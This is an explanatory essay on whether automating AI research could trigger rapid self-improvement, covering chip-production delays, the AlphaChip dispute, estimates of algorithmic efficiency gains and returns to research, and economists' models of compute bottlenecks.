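None of this growth required AI to design anything. Spending cannot keep rising so quickly for long, since another 16-fold increase would bring annual spending on AI chips to nearly $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the US economy. But revenue from AI might cover that. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power by three to four times a year and their revenue by four to five times. If that continued, sales of AI services could finance a growing stock of chips even if AI contributed nothing to research.

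### From a design to a working data centre

A company that wants to use a new chip must wait for several industries in turn.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Designing and checking the chip | 1 to 3 years |
| Making it in an existing factory | 3 to 5 months |
| Packaging and testing | about 6 weeks |
| Building and equipping a new chip factory, if needed | 2 to 4 years |
| Building a data centre | several months to 3 years |
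| Getting power to it | several months to 5 years |

Google designed, made and installed its first AI chip, called a TPU, in 15 months, which its engineers described as unusually quick. The design stage ends when the designers send a file to the factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The factory builds up the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, in more than a thousand steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, says this process takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips.

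Packaging joins the finished circuit to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI explains that they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with wiring too dense for ordinary packaging. A shortage of this packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and by late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced circuits. A better circuit design would have done little to relieve either shortage.

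When existing factories are full, making more chips requires building new ones. TSMC began construction of its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The factories that make memory and lithography machines also have to expand, and the slowest expansion limits how fast chip output can grow.

Data centres can be built faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Most projects wait longer for electricity. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the developer of a typical US power plant finished in 2023 had first applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports the International Energy Agency's finding that power production and distribution are barely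 keeping up with AI data centres.

The delays persist even though companies would pay a great deal to avoid them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the building's life, a larger loss than if the price of its electricity doubled.

A software improvement skips all these steps. If a programmer finds a way to run a model with 10% less computing, the company can install the new code on all its chips within days. A chip design that is 10% more efficient doesn't improve the chips already in use, and companies keep those for a long time. According to Epoch AI, the median AI chip was still training leading models 3.9 years after its release. Rapid growth in the number of chips reduces this disadvantage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of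 AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was less than a year old.

The generation time of the hardware loop runs from the start of one chip design until the finished chips can help with the next. This takes longer than a year, although Nvidia now announces a new generation of chips every year, because the company has several teams working on different generations at once. If the designers of a chip that goes on sale in 2027 finished their work in 2025, the chip cannot benefit from anything an AI discovers on the chips of 2026.

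Automating design could greatly shorten that period. Suppose design takes 24 months, production and packaging take six, and installation takes three. If AI cut design to one month, the cycle would fall from 33 months to ten. This applies only to designs that existing factories can make. Once those designs can't be improved further, the loop needs new manufacturing processes and factories, and each generation again takes several years.

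### AlphaChip

AI already does some chip design. The best-known example is a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. It handles floorplanning, or deciding where the parts of a chip should go. Each section of a chip contains many blocks of memory and a huge number of small logic circuits. A good layout keeps the connections between them short without crowding too many wires into one place.

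AlphaChip places a chip's memory blocks one at a time on an empty grid. A conventional program then fills in the small circuits, and the layout gets a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. Over many attempts, the neural network gets better at choosing positions that lead to high scores. Google's team first trained it on earlier TPU designs so it could apply what it learned to new ones. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, speed and area, whereas the engineers needed months.

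Other specialists disputed this. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's paper and released code. In their tests, it generally did worse than a commercial program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones. They also found that Google's version took starting positions from a commercial tool. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells such tools, argued that the original paper had left out the data needed to support its claims.

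Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They pointed out that the San Diego team had not trained the system on earlier designs, although learning from them was the main idea of the method. The team had also used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. Google's researchers said they had repeated their own work without the starting positions and got similar results. *Nature* investigated the complaints and kept the original paper, with an addendum that described the method more fully.

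The criticism about training is fair, so the San Diego results do not show that AlphaChip fails when used as intended. But outsiders cannot run the decisive comparison, because Google's chip designs are secret. The best evidence in AlphaChip's favour is that Google kept using it. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one TPU released in 2023, 15 of another, and 25 of the 2024 model, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in the human engineers' layouts. These gains are useful for an expensive chip but far smaller than the 41% a year of Moore's law, and 6% shorter wires do not make a chip 6% faster.

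### Recent examples, and the work that remains

General-purpose AI models now contribute to chip design too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. OpenAI used its own models on the chip it was developing with Broadcom, and in October 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, said the models had made parts of the design much smaller. He added that the changes were already on the engineers' list and that they would have reached them about a month later.

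In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor performed about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The agent used a university's model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could have made the chip without changes to the layout. Even so, the result is the clearest sign that AI can take a design through every stage. A leading AI chip, however, has tens of thousands of times as many transistors as a simple processor and is far harder to check.

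AI plays a smaller part in manufacturing. Light blurs patterns as small as those on a chip, so engineers distort the stencil, called a mask, to make the printed shape come out right. Calculating the masks for one chip can take tens of millions of hours of processor time. In 2024 TSMC began using Nvidia's software for this work, and Nvidia said that 350 of its AI computer systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. Most of the gain comes from running the calculation on faster chips. Nvidia also said that starting from a nearly correct mask generated by an AI model doubles the speed again.

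People still do most of the remaining work. They decide what a chip should do and are responsible for checking that it will. Checking is a serious obstacle, because an error discovered after manufacture causes months of delay. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14% of chip projects worked the first time. Machines already carry wafers around modern factories, but people develop new manufacturing processes and install the 165-tonne lithography machines. No robot can build a chip factory, so people do that too, and they also build the data centres and power lines.

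### Extending the record to AI researchers

The history of chips is good evidence that a field can keep making rapid progress for decades while new ideas get harder to find, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if millions of AI researchers joined at once. Steady growth lets us estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β, and very different pairs of values give the same r of 5. A thousandfold increase in researchers would at first make progress a thousand times as fast if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, but only about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The industry has never added researchers quickly enough for anyone to tell which pair is closer to the truth.

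Engineers also find more ways to reduce defects and costs as they make more chips, and chip output grew throughout the same decades as research. Bloom and colleagues attribute all the progress to research, so their calculation may overstate what extra researchers could achieve without a matching increase in production.

Chip research also needs experiments, and they are slow. An engineer who changes an early step in a manufacturing process may wait three months for finished wafers before learning whether it helped, while a researcher with a new training method can often try it on a small model in a day. Simulation can replace some of the chip tests, and better AI would improve the simulations, but the final test still has to be run in a factory. If a shortage of experiments would stall AI's work on software, it would probably stall its work on chips too.

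## Historical measurements of algorithms and the returns to research

Researchers measure progress in AI software by the compute it saves, because software has no equivalent of a transistor count. If training a model of a given ability took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Estimates of r for software compare the growth of this efficiency with the growth of research effort, and both are much harder to measure than in the chip industry.

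### Matching GPT-2

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of 3.0, and one that always gave it 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On the same machine, a job that took a month in 2019 would take about an hour in 2026.

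This averages 2.5 times a year, or one doubling every nine months. The figure may not hold for larger models. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and programmers hold contests to train a model that performs as well in the shortest time, so its training methods have received unusual attention. The loss also reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It does not reflect improvements in post-training, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

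### Estimates from published models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on models that companies have already released. One approach, described by Epoch AI, is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. Few models have exactly the same ability, so a single pair can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

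The other approach estimates how much extra compute contributed to AI progress and credits the rest to software. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this score rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Suppose the best score rises 16 points in a year while training compute quadruples. The compute accounts for 6.5 × ln 4, or about 9 points. The other 7 points equal the gain from tripling compute, so software efficiency has roughly tripled. But if compute had only doubled, it would account for 4.5 points, and the rest would mean that software efficiency had risen nearly sixfold. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so errors of this kind are likely.

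These calculations often assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. But a company with better methods may also have more chips, and then it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two improved its models. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this problem could make the best-known estimate of software's growth rate as much as nine times too high.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Whitfill, Aaron Scher and Ho each worked on newer estimates in 2025. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead ran their own training experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and their result depends on the size of the training run.

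| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5 times | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.1 to 2.5 times | |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
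| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The higher estimates mostly come from newer models and from test scores, which capture some of the gains from post-training. The largest recent gain came from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On some science and mathematics tests, the early ones improved as much as they would have with ten times the training compute, though each answer costs more to produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. But companies can train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

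A direct comparison supports a figure in the middle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but did much better on a broad exam called MMLU. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two to five times a year.

### Algorithms' share of recent progress

In Anthropic's December 2026 statement on its training compute, Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had usually been too high. If so, outsiders have probably credited too much of the recent improvement to compute and too little to software, as in the example where compute had only doubled. This favours the higher estimates in the table.

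Comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and training compute gives software's share of their combined growth. Training compute for notable models has grown by four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, software accounts for about 42% of the combined growth if its efficiency triples each year, and about 60% if it rises tenfold. If compute only doubles while software improves tenfold, the share is 77%. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a similar guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of progress.

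As a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* pointed out, Kaplan's figure of under 10²⁶ operations covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful ones may have used more. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That could be true even if software contributed most of the progress, because a company uses compute for much more than training the models it sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

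### Gains that grow with compute

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in that time. But both models are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Epoch AI finds the differences between them too small to explain such a gain. It suggests that a few changes helped large models much more than small ones, and that much of the remaining gain came from better data.

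Gundlach and colleagues measured how much individual algorithmic improvements contribute by training small models with and without each one and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included a better rule for adjusting the model's numbers and a better way of marking each word's position. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the savings implied a 21.7-fold gain in training efficiency, but all the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because some of them fix the same problem. Including published estimates for data and other changes they did not test, the total gain was about 76-fold from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

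The missing gain seemed to depend on scale. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer can look back at all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that the loss followed

loss = 1.9 + k / C^α,

where C is training compute and k is a constant for each design. The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. To halve the avoidable part of the loss, a Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 18-fold with each halving. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times when the avoidable loss was 3.4, and 29 times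 when it was 2.5.

Dividing compute better between a larger model and more training text is another improvement whose benefit grows with scale. In 2020 a team including Kaplan, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any increase into the model, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each for the same increase. Following the old rule wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

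When the gains are extrapolated to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 10²² operations, the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, and the other changes together a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally, the two scale-dependent improvements, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the total.

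Progress in software could be partly a product of growing compute, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. If developers stopped inventing anything and kept training the same kind of Transformer on ever more chips, their models' efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay flat relative to the Transformer they started with. A study that compares new models with old ones can therefore report steady software progress even in years when nobody has a new idea.

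The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by at least four orders of magnitude. Varying the difference between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a total gain of 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and almost no time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs might scale better than they did in these experiments. But in all of these variations, the two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the gain.

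GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the target stayed fixed, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor larger training runs can explain the 700-fold gain since 2019. The post-Transformer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied explain at most about a tenfold gain by 2023. Most of the remaining 70-fold gain must have come from better data, changes since 2023 or improvements they did not test. So large gains are possible without larger training runs, at least for small models.

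### What scale dependence means for a software loop

Cunningham and colleagues show how badly a software loop could stall with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 instead multiplies capability by 100. If real progress worked this way, millions of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful work.

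But past algorithmic progress may reflect what researchers were looking for more than what is possible. While companies were quadrupling their compute every year, they had good reason to look for methods that worked well at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers who expected no more chips would look for methods that make better use of the chips they have, as university laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems that do research could do the same.

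Scale dependence could even help a software loop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes it as part of a plausible argument either for or against an explosion. The leading companies already train at a scale where a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM would bring a very large gain at once, without new chips. But in small tests such a design might look only slightly better than a Transformer, or even worse, so finding it could require large experiments.

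### How much is better data

The other explanation for the rapid progress is that developers have better material to train on. Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's argument for this view the best. Millidge points out that early models learned from uncurated web pages, while developers now filter the text heavily and add text written by other AI models (synthetic data). Developers also spend heavily on practice tasks for post-training. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

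Some of these gains also depend on compute that the usual measure leaves out. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That counts as a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. The same problem arises when a larger model writes synthetic training data. As companies acquired more chips, they could train and run better teachers, and part of the benefit appeared in the statistics as better software.

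Better data does not always need more compute. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought data explained this better than scale-dependent algorithms did. Filtering web text is unlikely to explain the improvement alone, because one large comparison found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The larger gains probably came from synthetic data and practice tasks. Data could help drive a software loop if AI can write good practice tasks for its successors, but people remain a bottleneck if human experts have to write or check those tasks.

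### Estimating r

The method used for chips, dividing the growth rate of output by that of research effort, also works for software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied it to three areas of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort using a database of academic publications. They write that they counted papers, while Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors. Both counts are proxies for labour, and neither includes engineers who train models but don't publish.

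Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The example of accelerating progress with r = 1.39 is based on these estimates. But the 90% intervals are wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and those for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1. Wide intervals are to be expected, because the calculation uses only one average rate of software progress for each area rather than a year-by-year record.

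Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's own resources between 2022 and 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort as a whole grew about 3.2-fold. With software efficiency tripling, r is

ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research effort triple, which makes r equal to 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they conclude that feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. They also think efficiency more than triples each year, in which case estimates of r that assume a tripling would be too low.

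The value of r depends heavily on the chosen rate of software progress. The table shows r at different rates, with each measure of research effort unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r for language models, from publications | r from OpenAI's staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2.1 times | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 times | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Every rate in the table comes from a serious estimate, and the resulting values of r range from well below 1 to far above it. In the bottom row, r is probably too high for the publication measure, because it combines a recent rate of progress with growth in research from earlier years.

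### Corrections that would raise or lower r

Several omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out some of the gains from post-training and from the tools around a model. The estimate based on OpenAI's resources also ignores academic research, which OpenAI has often used. Universities' staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. The estimate would also rise if it accounted for brilliant researchers achieving more than many mediocre ones, if they do.

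Other corrections would lower r. If larger training runs produced part of the measured gain, research contributed less to it. For language models, an r of 1.9 would fall below 1 if growing compute caused more than 47% of software progress, counted in doublings. Training models for particular tests also makes software look better than it is. If the relevant output is intelligence, it may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

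The largest single reduction in r comes from accounting for the compute that experiments use. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which AI adds researchers but no chips, and labour contributes only a third of research effort. They then have to divide r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. If software improved tenfold a year, the estimate based on OpenAI's resources would still be only 0.7, but the one based on publications would be 1.3. Whether a third is the right weight depends on how easily researchers' labour can substitute for experiments.

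Some errors could make the estimate of r either too high or too low. Important ideas in language models came from computer vision, so a count limited to language research misses some of the work, but a broader count would include many papers unrelated to language. The true r is lower than the estimate if the number of uncounted researchers grew faster than the number counted, and higher if it grew more slowly. Software progress may also have sped up in recent years, which a single average rate would not show.

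These uncertainties affect judgements about present AI as well as predictions about full automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1, AI progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch AI's index raised research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' own reports that the actual effect has been at most about 9%. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and an effect of 9% would just exceed it.

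## Statistical evidence on whether software research needs more compute

An r above 1 speeds up progress only if the additional AI researchers have enough compute to test their ideas. This compute bottleneck is the strongest current argument that an intelligence explosion would need more hardware, and it does not depend on the ceiling claim.

### Adding researchers without adding chips

Economists use production functions to describe how two inputs combine. The standard one for this problem is

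Y = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of AI labour, and Y is the resulting pace of research. Each equals 1 at the start, so Y = 6 means research is six times as fast as it was then, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can substitute for the other.

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. With ten times the labour, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63, so

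Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63)^(−5) ≈ 2.8.

Multiplying labour by 100 raises Y to about 6. As labour keeps growing, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so Y cannot exceed 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make research at most 32 times as fast.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. At σ = 0, the extreme case, they work like taxis and drivers, where a firm with ten taxis on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL). Research speed then has no maximum, but with K fixed, a hundred times the labour makes research only ten times as fast.

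| ρ | σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 35 | about 320,000 | none |

The maximum also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. The formula weights them equally, but if compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, the maximum for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

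Even a maximum speed-up of 32 times would allow a year of progress in under two weeks, but research would not stay that fast, because ideas get harder to find. A software loop accelerates only while r multiplied by the percentage gain in research speed from 1% more labour is above 1. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, 1% more labour speeds up research by 0.5% at the start, 0.28% with a hundred times the labour and 0.06% with a million times. For the loop to keep accelerating, r would have to be above 2 at the start, then above 3.5, then above about 17, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

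### What AI companies' spending suggests

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. According to Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. Epoch AI researchers had used an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, 0.7, to argue that a software loop would soon stall, but manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

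For more direct evidence, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace researchers, companies should have moved their budgets towards chips. For a company that spends its money as productively as possible, the production function implies

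ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant,

where H is the number of human researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of computing. If computing halves in price relative to wages and a company then gives each researcher twice as much of it, σ is 1. If compute per researcher does not change, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and training compute from Epoch AI's records. They got wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental cost of the chips each company probably had. They also allowed for lasting differences between the companies.

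This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and extra AI researchers could speed up research without limit.

In the second version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of compute, because useful experiments may have to get larger as models do. They divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training to estimate how many experiments near the size of its largest models the company could run. Their estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In the theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for taxis and drivers.

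The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, the largest training run grows tenfold, and the company gives each researcher ten times as much compute. Measured in compute, the price has halved and the amount per researcher has risen tenfold, which implies a σ of about 3.3. But if the input is measured in large experiments, its price has risen fivefold, because each experiment needs ten times the compute at half the price. Each researcher still runs as many experiments as before, which implies a σ of zero.

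Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay and compute | 2.77 | 0.13 |

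The evidence for substitution is weaker than they suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The estimate of σ from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Changing the compute prices lowers σ to 0.89, which would imply a maximum speed, though a high one of roughly 300 times today's.

The estimates in the last column have a more basic problem. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. A σ near zero then shows only that staff numbers did not follow relative prices once the calculation allowed for the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio also conflicts with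 the much higher share for research that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to prefer the second version. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weak because they calculated research compute from training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

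### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about which experiments are useful. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson likewise identifies whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key question in the debate.

If experiments can keep testing models of the same ability, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a small test model lets a laboratory train two with the compute it used for one. If the same advance also halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, K and L both double in the production function, and so does output Y, whatever the value of ρ. The loop then accelerates whenever r is above 1, as it would with no compute bottleneck.

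If instead an experiment must use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, better software does not increase the number of experiments a company can run. A company with 1,000 units of research compute and a largest run of 1,000 units can run 100 such experiments. Doubling algorithmic efficiency makes the models in those experiments and the largest model more capable, but the limit is still 100. To run more, the company needs to get more chips or shrink its largest training run.

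A company could stop trying to make its best AI more capable and work on matching that AI's ability with a smaller model that needs less compute. Experiments would then need less compute too. Anyone who accepts that human-level intelligence is a ceiling should expect companies to do this once they reach that level, because no better kind of mind would be available. The ceiling claim therefore weakens the other argument for hardware, which is that experiments must keep growing.

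There is some evidence that large experiments matter below any such ceiling. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho adds that training models to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. The Transformer's growing advantage over older designs is further evidence of this. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that researchers from leading AI companies also thought compute would likely be a bottleneck, even with 900 times as much thinking going into research.

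Davidson replies that if near-full-size experiments were essential, software progress should already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments that the world could run fell sharply, yet software progress did not slow. This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. The number of large experiments at each leading company may not have fallen, because those companies' own budgets grew so quickly. Larger training runs may also have produced part of the measured software progress, which would have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas.

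### Getting more from the same chips

Even if large experiments are the best kind, researchers might learn to use less compute. A laboratory can train a series of small models and extrapolate from the results to a large one. If it can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. It can also stop unpromising runs early or choose more carefully which ones to start.

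Suppose AI researchers find a way to make every experiment a thousand times smaller. In the production function, K effectively rises from 1 to 1,000, and with ρ = −0.2 the maximum speed rises from 32 to 32,000. This gain happens only once, so for the loop to keep accelerating, they would have to keep shrinking their experiments and still learn from them. At some size, a model becomes too simple to show anything about larger models.

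Early evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, an ability researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) expresses this ability as a compute multiplier and finds that it has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. One forecasting model had assumed about 8 points per doubling. With the faster rate, better taste alone causes progress to accelerate in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that the trend continues, and *TasteVal* calls it a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

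Some improvements, such as more efficient code, better tools and better practice material, hardly need experiments on large models. Davidson argues that a software loop needs only one such route to work, so compute would block it only if all of them failed. But the easy routes may run out. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. They expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which research accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can also improve the parts that had lagged.

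Davidson has other reasons to expect less of a bottleneck than in manufacturing. Economists' estimates mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over changes of a millionfold. The data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Over longer periods, firms can also reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, which might take a factory years but fast-thinking AI systems only weeks.

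Davidson also thinks the predicted maximum speeds are too low. If ρ were −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress six times as fast as today's human staff. He considers any maximum below ten times the current speed implausible, and suggests that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. His view rests mainly on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, so someone who expects a strong bottleneck can accept a low maximum instead.

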